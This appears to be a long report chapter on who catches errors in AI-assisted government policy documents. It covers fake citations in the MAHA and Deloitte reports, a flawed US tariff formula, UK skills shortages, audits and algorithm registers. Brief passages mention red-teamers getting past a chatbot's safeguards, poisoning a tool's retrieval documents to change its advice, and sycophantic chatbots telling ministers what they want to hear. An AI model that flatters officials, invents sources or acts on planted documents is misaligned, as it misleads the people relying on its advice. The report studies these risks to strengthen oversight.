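Direct evidence on politicians is scarce partly because it is hard to get. AlgorithmWatch concentrated on government officials because freedom-of-information rules often do not cover politicians outside government, and it acknowledges that it could see only part of how governments use chatbots. But politicians do take part in experiments. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes one that tested whether evidence changes the views of 232 elected local policymakers in the United States, including mayors and school board members. Researchers could give a similar group briefings with one wrong figure and one missing objection, tell half of them that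 an AI system wrote the briefings, and count how many notice each fault. They could also let some participants question a chatbot about the briefing, to test whether doing so helps them find the faults or makes them dismiss their doubts.

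## Who has found the errors so far

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but several governments have published policy documents with serious mistakes, and the public record shows who noticed them. It was usually an outsider with the published document and some spare time. No minister or legislator found the mistake in any of the cases here, although several reacted once it was in the news.

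### Seven missing studies in a week

On 22 May 2025 the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission, led by US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic illness in children, which Kennedy said rested on "gold-standard" science. A week later, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, by two reporters at the news site NOTUS, showed that seven of the report's sources did not appear to exist. The reporters had spent five days going through all 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*.

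They needed no special access. They searched for the titles, looked at the journals' tables of contents and emailed the people named as authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written the paper on teenage anxiety listed under her name. They also asked researchers whose studies did exist whether the commission had described their work correctly, and found mistakes that a search engine would have missed. The commission had cited one study to show that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the study did not include therapy. Another study, which it cited on children's sleep, was of college students.

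The White House blamed the errors on formatting. The administration removed the seven references and said that the substance of the report was unchanged. That defence is weak for at least one claim, that doctors overprescribe in 25–40% of mild asthma cases. The report based this claim on a missing paper with Harold Farber as its supposed first author. Farber had done similar research, but it covered only one public insurance programme in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015, so citing it would not have justified a national figure.

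Nobody has confirmed that AI invented the studies. Some of the report's web links contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to sources, so somebody probably used that software for part of the reference list. The experts PolitiFact (2025) interviewed treated AI as only a possible explanation.

### Deloitte in Australia and Newfoundland

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose benefits for missing appointments or failing to meet other requirements. Deloitte's report is dated 4 July 2025.

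Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media to false references in Deloitte's report. Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025) show that a journalist sent the department a list of errors on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. Rudge told Newsday that he was more worried by an invented quotation from a judge, because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report.

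AI use is confirmed in this case. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it, without telling the department at the time, to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. The firm later accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. According to the department, when the errors came out, Deloitte staff apologised for poorly transcribed citations without mentioning AI. The firm attributed the errors to AI in a letter to a different ministry.

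The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587, or about 22% of the A$440,000 price. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, corrected the report and said the findings still stood. In a letter of apology in October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed its own review procedures. The department had not caught the errors before publication either.

Deloitte had also written a ten-year health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which the province released on 29 May 2025. The 526-page plan cost nearly C$1.6 million. Almost six months later, a local news site reported that at least four of the plan's citations were false or untraceable (The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). Its reporter used the same method as NOTUS. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, told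 him that her team had never done the cost-effectiveness study listed under its name, or had the financial data for one. Deloitte had cited the study to support the claim, which may well be true, that paying staff to stay is cheaper than recruiting and training new ones.

Deloitte admitted using AI for "a small number of research citations" and again stood by its recommendations. Chris Bruce, who lives in the province, complained to the accountants' professional regulator, which opened an investigation, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. Bruce mainly wanted an admission that selling false sources is fraudulent. He also objected that Deloitte had worked backwards, because researchers should review the evidence before drawing conclusions. If a consultancy can replace its references without changing any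 recommendations, the references probably had little to do with how it reached them.

The Canadian errors were no harder to find than the American ones, but they probably lasted longer because fewer people were looking. By November, reporters had a reason to look, because Radio-Canada had found false citations in the province's education plan in September, according to CTV News, and the Australian case had made international news in October.

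### The same mistake in 2026

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The news outlet News24 found the fake references, ITWeb (2026) reported. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026), which does not confirm that AI produced them. The damage was limited because the draft was out for public comment and had not taken effect.

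A year after the MAHA report, Kennedy's department had the same problem in two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The department wanted grant recipients to teach "body literacy", meaning how the body works when healthy. Local governments and non-profits were suing the department, and Kate Talmor reported in a sworn declaration for them that five of the seven articles cited could not be found as described. Two seemed to be wholly invented, and three had titles similar to those of articles in other journals. The plaintiffs filed this evidence about three weeks after the notices came out, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. They had a strong incentive to check the footnotes, because the department had cancelled existing grants.

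In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the department's references to nonexistent sources "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but nobody has shown that the department used AI. The court blocked the new policy while the case continues. It would very likely have done so even if every reference had been real, because it also found the requirements vague, poorly supported and largely unexplained.

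Two further cases come from Australia. In 2025 the communications minister published a report on age-checking technology to support the country's social media ban for under-16s. About a year later, a submission to a Senate inquiry identified at least two faulty citations, and The Guardian then found six, according to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026). The report's authors first denied using AI, then said they had used it to edit some paragraphs but not for the references. Most of the report relies on their own tests of the technology, which the faulty citations don't affect. In October 2026 Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund on an AI-aided university report with fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

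### Vietnam's 46% tariff

The American tariffs of April 2025 are a better test of skill, because the error was in the method and the source was real. The formula is in the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. Suppose that the United States imports goods worth $m$ from a country and sells it goods worth $x$. The office wanted the tariff that would cut imports by exactly the size of the deficit, $m - x$:

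$$\text{tariff} = \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon \, \varphi \, m}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%, and $\varphi$ is the share of a tariff that is passed on to the import price. The office set $\varepsilon$ at 4 and $\varphi$ at 0.25. These multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. For Vietnam that was about 90%. The administration halved the result, with a minimum of 10%, and announced a tariff of 46% (the extra percentage point is presumably due to rounding).

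Two days after the announcement, Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, economists at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, identified a mistake in AEI's *President Trump’s Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025). The office had defined $\varphi$ as the response of import prices, but had taken its value from evidence on retail prices, which rise less because shops absorb some of the cost. The study the office cited had found that tariffs pass almost fully into import prices, with a value of 0.945. With that number, Vietnam's tariff becomes

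$$46\% \times \frac{0.25}{0.945} \approx 12.2\%$$

and most countries on the list drop to the 10% minimum.

This check was possible only because the office had published its formula. Observers had already worked out from the announced rates that officials had divided deficits by imports, but nobody could have recovered $\varepsilon$ and $\varphi$ from the rates because the two cancel out. Corinth and Veuger needed the office's two numbers, the study it cited, and enough economics to know that import prices differ from retail prices.

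An unnamed White House official replied that shoppers choose between cars on retail prices, and that the office could have set $\varepsilon$ at 2, which would have doubled the tariffs. The first point fails because the office's $\varepsilon$ measures how imports respond to import prices. The second has some merit, since the office cited evidence that the long-run value is near 2. But using 2 and 0.945 together gives Vietnam a tariff of about 24%, still roughly half the announced rate. AEI's *Trump’s Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) reports that one of the cited study's authors sided with the critics. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) also support the critics with later data, estimating that 80–100% of the new tariffs passed into tariff-inclusive import prices.

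The administration did not correct the error after it was found. President Trump changed the rates a week after announcing them, but the order's title, as listed by the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, refers to other countries' retaliation and "alignment", not to the error. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that tariffs in December 2025 still closely tracked the trade deficits of 2024. No one took responsibility for the formula either. The White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers, whose chairman said that someone else in the administration had suggested it. The director of the National Economic Council pointed to the trade office.

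Critics alleged that a chatbot had written the formula, but nobody has shown that one did. This hardly matters for this check, because 0.25 is the wrong value whoever chose it. Corinth and Veuger also had a more basic objection, that trade deficits depend on investment flows, supply chains and geography as well as trade barriers. If they are right, the formula itself is flawed, and 12.2% is only its correctly calculated result.

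### A graduate student and a spreadsheet

People made errors like this long before chatbots. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which reported that rich countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1% a year. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to support spending cuts.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class assignment and couldn't. He asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it. One formula left out five of the 20 countries. In April 2013, more than three years after the original paper, Herndon and his professors Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a corrected average of 2.2%.

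The famous spreadsheet slip moved the average by only about 0.3 percentage points on its own. Most of the gap came from missing years of data and the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff had given each country equal weight, so a single terrible year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. They admitted the slip but defended the weighting, and pointed out that growth was still lower in the high-debt group. Without their spreadsheet, Herndon would have known only that his answer differed from theirs.

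### Why most known errors are fake references

| Document | Who found the errors | What they worked from | Time after publication | AI use | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | NOTUS reporters | Report, emails to authors | 1 week | Suspected | References removed |
| Deloitte, Australia | Welfare-law academic | Report | About 7 weeks | Admitted | Correction, partial refund, apology |
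| Deloitte, Newfoundland | Local reporter | Report, emails to authors | Nearly 6 months | Admitted | Regulator's investigation |
| South African AI policy | News24 | Draft policy | About 2 weeks | Suspected | Withdrawal |
| US teenage-pregnancy notices | Plaintiffs | Notices | About 3 weeks | Suspected | Court blocked the policy, mainly on other grounds |
| Australian age-check report | Senate submission, then The Guardian | Report | About a year | Admitted for editing, denied for references | Authors defended the references |
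| US tariff formula | Think-tank economists | Formula and cited study | 2 days | Alleged, never shown | No correction |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | Graduate student | Authors' spreadsheet | 3 years | None | Authors admitted the slip |

The people in the second column were skilled and mostly independent, but almost none of them could make the author respond. When their findings led to action, it was usually because someone else had power over the author, such as a judge or a client who could ask for money back.

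When officials catch a fake reference before publication, they delete it and the press doesn't report it, so the reported cases are not evidence that outsiders are better than officials at finding errors. Outsiders could also check only what governments had published, which excludes most briefings to ministers.

The bigger distortion is in which kinds of error get found. Anyone can search for a cited title, and the result is close to a yes or no. An omission leaves nothing to search for, and a poor assumption may look reasonable to everyone except a specialist. Suppose that a hundred policy reports contain 20 invented references and 80 serious omissions or bad assumptions, and that readers find 80% of the invented references but only 5% of the other errors. The public will then hear of 16 invented references and 4 other errors, so invented references will seem to make up 80% of the errors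 instead of 20%.

Those numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. Finding them would require fully checking randomly chosen reports, including ones that look fine. But when checkers in these cases went beyond whether a source existed, they tended to find something worse, such as the misread studies in the MAHA report or the weighting in the debt paper. CovidSim's outside reviewers, by contrast, focused mostly on its untidy code.

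Fake references have been a useful warning that nobody checked the rest of a document. In November, Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, ran a headline in its *Weekend reads* (2026) suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If so, the remaining errors will look more like another one on the Australian journalist's list. Deloitte had cited a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about modular system design. According to the journalist, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. If someone corrected the title, a program that checks only whether sources exist would pass the citation.

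## Where the technical capacity is now

A checker would have to read Carney's article to notice that Deloitte had misused it. Finding out why a language model misuses sources requires knowing how the model works, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies that sell such models.

The table compares nine groups on the four conditions of scrutiny, mainly as they stand in Britain. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

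| Group | Skill | Access | Independence | Power to compel answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers | Highest on the model, little on the policy | Full | None | None over ministries |
| Consultancies | High, but for hire | Whatever the client allows | Weak if they want the next contract | None |
| Ministries | Uneven | Good for their own models, poor for commercial ones | Weak, since they use the advice | Over their own staff, and over suppliers by contract |
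| Central banks | High | Full for models they build | Free of ministers, but not of their own models | Over their own staff |
| Specialist state institutes | Very high on AI | Early, if suppliers agree | Good towards suppliers, weaker towards government | None |
| Universities | High | Published material, and more by invitation | Mostly good | None |
| Auditors | Good on process, more limited on AI | Government files | High | Can demand documents but not impose changes |
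| Journalists | Good at tracing sources | Published documents, leaks, freedom-of-information requests | High | Publicity only |
| Legislators | Low on average | What ministers and witnesses tell them | High in opposition, lower in the governing party | Can question ministers in public |

No group meets all four conditions. Central banks come close for the forecasting models they build, but they cannot judge their own models independently. An outside check therefore usually needs two groups, such as academics to find an error and members of parliament to make a minister respond to it.

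### Britain's unfilled jobs

The most detailed figures on ministries come from *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the cross-party group of MPs that examines government spending. It cites a National Audit Office survey in which 70% of 87 government bodies had trouble recruiting and keeping people with AI skills. In 2024 the civil service failed to fill about half of the digital and data jobs it advertised. Pay is one reason. The gap between public and private pay for technical architects, who design how IT systems fit together, was 35%, or £30,000 a year.

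Digital and data specialists made up 5.4% of the UK civil service, compared with a private-sector benchmark of 8–12%. DSIT told the committee that the government relied too much on outsourcing for the more technical jobs. According to UK Parliament, the government estimated by 2023 that it had fewer than half the digital professionals it needed.

These figures are only a rough guide to who can check policy advice. Economists and statisticians build and check most of the government's policy models, but they belong to other professions. They can question a discount rate, though they may not know how to test a chatbot. Many digital specialists build websites and have never tested a forecast.

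Skill also varies a lot between organisations. Sarah Munby, then DSIT's most senior official, described "an extremely mixed picture" in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). She singled out the Met Office (the national weather service) and Ordnance Survey (the mapping agency) for doing interesting work.

The government wants digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030. Mian (2026), Munby's successor, told the committee in July that the share was still about 5%. He also said the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills, so the target can hardly be based on how many AI specialists departments need.

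The central digital service also can't make departments hire anyone. In a letter of 11 May, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Mian explained that a department may need permanent digital staff and have the money for them, but still be unable to recruit them. It may then keep using temporary workers. He estimated that departments would save £105.5 million a year if they adopted the government's digital pay scheme and replaced those workers with employees.

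A week later Mian reported a series of delays, which Beyond the Vote also summarises:

| What the committee had asked for | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| A way to measure the cost of outdated IT systems | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Tracking of the money for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| A framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Digital progress in annual reports, and digital skills on boards | June 2026 | December 2026 |

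He attributed the first delay to the time it took to "put sufficient resource in place". DSIT estimated that 28% of central government systems were outdated. Besides reducing efficiency, these systems make scrutiny harder, because a checker can't trace an AI system's data if nobody can get it out of a computer that its maker no longer supports.

The government is also short of people who know how to buy technology. It spends about £14 billion a year with technology suppliers. *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues* (Markson, 2025) reports the committee's finding that only 15 people in a commercial network of 6,000 manage those suppliers full-time. That is nearly £1 billion a year per person, although other staff presumably do some of this work alongside other duties. A new centre of expertise was to have 24 specialists.

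The departments later marked several of the committee's recommendations on suppliers as closed. In June 2026 the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, replied that members were "not yet reassured", according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). The departments had not told the committee what share of their commercial staff were digital experts.

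### A hundred specialists with a different job

The British government can attract highly skilled people when it makes a special effort. The AI Security Institute, which it set up in 2023 to study the dangers of advanced AI, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million this year.

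These specialists are good at finding faults. They got past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and they report what they find to the companies so that the companies can fix it. This does not show whether they also check policy advice.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help someone build a weapon), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Advice on economic, health or climate policy is not among them. The institute keeps some of its work private, so it may do more than it publishes.

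Some of the AI Security Institute's research comes close to testing the quality of AI policy advice. In April 2026 it published work on making language models less sycophantic, which could help a department whose chatbot tells ministers what they want to hear. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* makes "critical overreliance" on AI a priority, but its examples are energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications. It also mentions an interest in how people use AI in healthcare, education and justice. The fact that the institute has tested a model doesn't mean ministers can rely on its advice, because a test of whether a model helps hackers doesn't show whether its briefing on identity cards left out the best objection.

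The institute's access also depends on the companies' consent, because it has no regulatory power. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not get information about how the top models are trained, but the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if companies explain their methods in general terms and withhold the details. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that the government had spent the previous weeks working with AI companies and the US government to retain access to models before release. A legal right to that access would have left less to negotiate.

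Staying independent can cost people who know the industry a lot of money. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was heading for $900 billion.

Widening the institute's remit may be the quickest way to bring more technical skill to checking policy advice. A few of its specialists could test the tools used to draft briefings, working with economists or doctors who know the subject. That would leave fewer people looking for security flaws, and the institute would still be part of the government whose advice it was checking.

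### What legislators know

A lobbyist for a large technology company told Dunn that perhaps only 30 British parliamentarians have any real understanding of AI. This is a guess by someone whose employer may benefit if legislators are easily impressed, so it isn't a reliable count.

Surveys are slightly better evidence. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out for a network of AI policy professionals, 23% of MPs felt that they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. That would be about 150 of the 650 MPs. The sample may have been about 100 MPs, roughly as many as in the Appraise survey that Carter describes in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, in which case the true share could easily be 8 percentage points higher or lower. Since the survey, the 2024 election has replaced about half of the House of Commons, and chatbots have become far more familiar.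 More importantly, the question measured how confident MPs were in their understanding, and that confidence may be misplaced.

Zambia's parliament surveyed all its members and staff before designing an AI training programme. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026), 59% of respondents said they understood the ethical issues and 47% the privacy concerns, while 92% wanted continuous training. The survey also found widespread misconceptions about AI, so some respondents probably overestimated their understanding. The published figures don't separate members from staff. The outside team that helped run the survey also delivered the training, so it had an interest in finding a need for it.

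Dunn writes that few British parliamentarians have a technical background, though he doesn't give a count. His examples suggest that legislators can use a chatbot without knowing much about it. When the scientist James Phillips warned a group of MPs in 2021 that AI models could reflect somebody else's politics, one of them asked him what AI was. More recently, after three hours of speeches full of phrases typical of ChatGPT, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat accused his colleagues of reading out its text.

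People who know about AI may have a stake in it. Dunn counted 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. They may well ask the best questions, but listeners need to know about their interests.

Parliaments have started AI training, mainly for their own staff. More than two-thirds of the Austrian parliament's staff have completed basic AI training. In France, 41% of the National Assembly's administrative staff were using AI tools by 2025, and the Assembly has since adopted rules for them. Canada's House of Commons is planning training for members and political staff, focused on security risks.

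This training is useful, but most of it is about using AI safely. Someone who completes it should know not to paste a confidential document into a public chatbot, but may still not know what to ask about a growth forecast. A participant from Norway's parliament raised the further problem that party advisers may know much more about AI than the members they work for. A member may then depend on an adviser's account of the technology, just as a minister depends on officials.

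Chatbots could also help legislators and ministers ask better questions. The Institute for Government thinks better-informed ministers should be able to challenge officials more constructively, but warns that a chatbot could give ministers superficial talking points that they become too attached to.

Legislators don't need to be experts if they have good support. At the Public Accounts Committee's hearing in January 2025, Clifton-Brown told visiting parliamentarians, who had just attended an AI workshop, that they were probably "much more expert on this than we are". His committee still got Munby to admit that the government had "very serious challenges". The committee was working from a National Audit Office report, and the head of that office attended the hearing. Some parliaments also have science offices that can explain technical evidence to members.

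### What the customer of a commercial model can see

A department that buys access to a commercial language model can see its own prompts, the answers, the price and whatever documents the supplier provides. It usually can't see the training data, and it may not see the supplier's standing instructions to the model, which can be political. Dunn quotes an instruction for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to avoid "woke" answers.

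In *Governing with AI*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues argue that governments often have to rely on suppliers' own assessments because they lack documentation, audit trails or explanations of how a model behaves. Confidentiality clauses can also block scrutiny. Régis and colleagues want contracts to include audit rights, information about training data, clear documentation and a guarantee that the customer can move its data elsewhere. A department could also ask for permission to publish its own test results.

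Many governments are too small to get such terms alone, so Régis and colleagues suggest that they buy together, as some did with vaccines. This is a good idea, because a supplier can refuse one small customer much more easily than 20. But a right to audit is of little use to a department with nobody to carry one out.

Competition between suppliers may also help less than it appears to. A British government purchasing system gives departments access to 598 AI suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. Many of these suppliers presumably build their products on the same few American or Chinese models, so a department that switches suppliers may still get advice with the same omissions.

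No contract can fully protect a customer whose supplier has to obey a foreign government. Dunn reports that the US government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted its demands. Anthropic's Claude is one of the two models behind the UK Treasury's chatbot. Having a second model is a sensible precaution because the Treasury could fall back on it if it lost Claude, but officials would have to test that model separately.

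The French National Assembly lets staff use cloud-based AI tools only with public information. For its most sensitive work, such as transcribing private committee hearings, it runs the software on its own servers. This protects the data, reduces the Assembly's dependence on cloud providers and gives it more control over when the software changes, but it requires IT staff who can run the software.

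### When the models and the experts both come from abroad

Régis and colleagues argue that dependence on suppliers harms smaller countries most, because they have limited regulatory capacity and little presence in the bodies that set international standards. About a third of countries now use AI to support policy design and implementation. Peru's water regulator, for example, uses it to estimate how much investment the sector needs.

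Zambia's parliament had to look abroad for some of the expertise for its two-day workshop, which the University of Pretoria in South Africa helped to deliver along with the National Institute of Public Administration. If a Zambian ministry bought a forecast based on an American model, a member of parliament who doubted it might need help from a third country to question it. Zambia is trying to build more capacity at home by appointing enthusiastic members and staff as "digital champions", who try out new tools and advise their colleagues. Because they are chosen for their enthusiasm, they may be better at persuading colleagues to use the tools than at finding faults in them.

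Lower-income countries still have knowledge of local conditions that foreign suppliers need. India's monsoon forecasts, for example, relied on Indian rainfall records as well as foreign models. A government with little money to check AI advice should probably start by having its own meteorologists compare such forecasts with local rain gauge readings, which they can do without access to the model's workings.

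### When it is better to hire the expertise

It would be wasteful for governments to try to employ every kind of expert. The sensitivity analysis of CovidSim, for example, required a supercomputer and specialist software that a health ministry might need once in a decade. Specialists who work for many clients also see more systems than an official in one department, and they don't have to please a minister.

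Suppose a model tester costs a department £120,000 a year as an employee, including pension and overheads, or £1,200 a day as a consultant. The consultant is cheaper if the department needs fewer than 100 days of work a year. A review of an epidemic model might take 30 days, so the department should hire a consultant for that. Testing a chatbot after every update, and answering officials' questions about it, could easily fill a year. Mian's estimate that departments could save £105.5 million by replacing temporary digital workers suggests that they often hire by the day for ongoing work.

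Régis and colleagues warn that building everything at home can also slow innovation and create new single points of failure. In 2025 a fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service disabled 647 government systems, and people lost essential services for weeks. Private suppliers fail too, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and government agencies. It is sensible to avoid depending on any one system, public or private.

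Dunn found that British government bodies have awarded more than £476 million in contracts for AI-related consultancy, mostly since 2022. That would fund the AI Security Institute for about seven years, though the consultants may have done a lot of useful work that the institute doesn't do. But a department loses the consultants' expertise when the contract ends, unless someone on its staff has learned from them.

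A department also needs enough in-house skill to describe the job and judge the result, which the Public Accounts Committee calls being an "intelligent customer". Australia's employment department missed the invented references in its A$440,000 report from Deloitte. The two reporters who checked the MAHA report's citations took five days. The same time from two officials, each costing A$150,000 a year, would have cost the department about A$6,000, or just over 1% of Deloitte's price. The officials would have needed to know the welfare system to judge whether the sources supported Deloitte's argument, but they would not have needed to know anything about AI. The department runs the welfare system, so it presumably employs people who know it.

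## Audits, registers and disclosure rules

A department may employ people who could check its AI advice but never ask them to. Audits are one remedy, because an auditor chooses what to examine and publishes the findings. Disclosure rules are cheaper, and require departments to list their AI tools or label the results, so that outsiders at least know there is something to check. Several governments have introduced such rules since 2019, but they were mostly designed for decisions about individuals, such as benefit claims and visas, and often don't cover advice on policy.

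### What an auditor would examine

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) lists questions for the audit and risk committees of British public bodies. Public auditors from Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have written joint guidance on auditing machine learning. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, published a framework in 2021 that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. None of this guidance is specifically about policy advice, but most of it would work for a tool like Parlex, which British officials use to prepare briefings from parliamentary records.

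An auditor would start with the tool's purpose. The National Audit Office wants organisations to understand the business need before they choose the technology. The auditor would also compare the stated purpose with how officials use the tool. A tool approved for finding old speeches may end up summarising the case for a bill. The Department for Transport changed the use of its rail model in a similar way.

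The committee should ask where the data came from, how complete they are and whether the organisation has a legal basis for using them. According to the National Audit Office, overestimating the quality of one's own data is a recurring cause of failure. If the committee asked these questions about Parlex, it would learn that Parlex's debates start in 2020.

An auditor needs a standard that the department set in advance to judge performance, because otherwise the department can call any result a success. The European auditors recommend obtaining the code and data where possible and rerunning at least part of the model, rather than relying on the paperwork alone. They also warn that developers tend to optimise one numerical score and neglect fairness and transparency. The American framework puts more emphasis on monitoring after launch.

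The National Audit Office wants clear accountability for AI, even when it is built into other companies' products. This is difficult because officials can hardly answer for a summary if they don't know that AI wrote it. Microsoft and Google now include AI in their office software by default, and other mainstream products run it in the background, where users don't always notice it.

On security, the National Audit Office concentrates on data breaches, manipulation of models and the links between old and new systems. Anyone who can add documents to the collection that a policy tool searches can change its advice without altering the model, so an auditor should also check who has permission to add them.

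The guidance is least detailed on how people use the output. The National Audit Office tells committees to ask about overreliance on automation in general, but not to ask how a particular recommendation affected a decision. An auditor could find out by picking 30 briefings at random and comparing the tool's draft, the official's final version and the source documents. If one briefing in ten reaches the minister without an important objection that was in the sources, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one such briefing.

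Unlike outside researchers, public auditors have a legal right to see government documents, but the law also limits what they can conclude. The National Audit Office may not question the merits of policy objectives, so it could report that a minister had relied on an untested forecast, but not that the minister should have pursued a different objective. The European Court of Auditors is even more restricted when it audits the ECB, because the bank's statute limits it to examining the efficiency of the bank's management. It could probably ask how the ECB tests its forest model of inflation, but not whether the bank should have acted on the model's warnings in 2025.

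### Nine Dutch algorithms and 433 AI systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit has done more of this work than most. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using, checking governance, data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three met all its basic requirements. The six that failed included the police's system for predicting where and when crime was likely. Their problems included poor control over how the algorithms performed, a risk of bias, and weak protection against leaks and unauthorised access.

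The auditors needed access to the organisations to find most of these faults, whereas reporters found invented references by reading published documents. The court chose the nine algorithms itself, so its results don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are faulty.

In 2024 the court ran a broader but less detailed survey, in which 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, were in the public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. Registration was not yet a general legal duty, so leaving a system out did not necessarily break the law. The true situation may be worse, because an organisation can't report a system that its head office doesn't know about.

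The nine algorithms in the 2022 audit all helped to run public services or enforce rules. None advised ministers on policy, so even the best-known public audit of government algorithms provides little evidence about AI policy advice. Similar faults seem at least as likely in policy tools, since one-sided briefings usually don't prompt complaints the way wrong benefit decisions do.

### Where Britain's register stops

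British departments describe their tools in a public register using a template, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS, 2023). Under its guidance, each record has a short explanation for the general public and a longer section for journalists, campaigners and other specialists. The longer section includes the role of the senior official accountable for the tool.

The register became compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or have "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) restricts the rule to operational decisions about particular people, organisations or groups. It excludes analytical models that support "broad government policy-making",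 such as those behind a budget, and leaves them to the Aqua Book.

The policy gives QCovid as an example of a tool that departments must register, because officials used its scores to add people to the shielding list. Oddly, a department would not have had to register CovidSim even if it had run the model itself, although CovidSim helped persuade ministers to lock down the whole country. Models of overall demand for a public service are also exempt, though this kind of forecast went wrong at NHS Test and Trace in 2020.

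The threshold for registration is similar for language models. Departments must register software that summarises the public's responses to a consultation, but not an official's occasional use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting. Parlex falls between these two cases. It doesn't deal with the public, and its influence on any decision is hard to establish, so its makers may have registered it voluntarily, as the policy allows. If they hadn't registered it, outsiders might never have learned about the gap in its debates.

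Enforcement is also weak. Ian Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that the ATRS is a government policy, not a law, and that teams asking for money for a tool within its scope must commit to publishing a record before they receive the funds. The instructions for applicants in the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) are more lenient, since a team that answers "no" to this commitment must explain why but won't automatically be rejected. A department that uses the free version of Copilot doesn't have to ask for money, so the funding requirement doesn't apply. Each department also draws up its own list of the tools the rules cover, as the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes, so a tool can stay off the register because somebody misjudged its influence.

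Murray told Parliament in November 2025 that departments and other bodies had published "over 36" records (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025)). That would be about two for each of the 17 first-phase departments after 21 months. The count may have been out of date even then. More seriously, nobody can say what share of the government's AI tools the records cover, because there is no central tally of every tool in use, as Murray also confirmed in the February answer.

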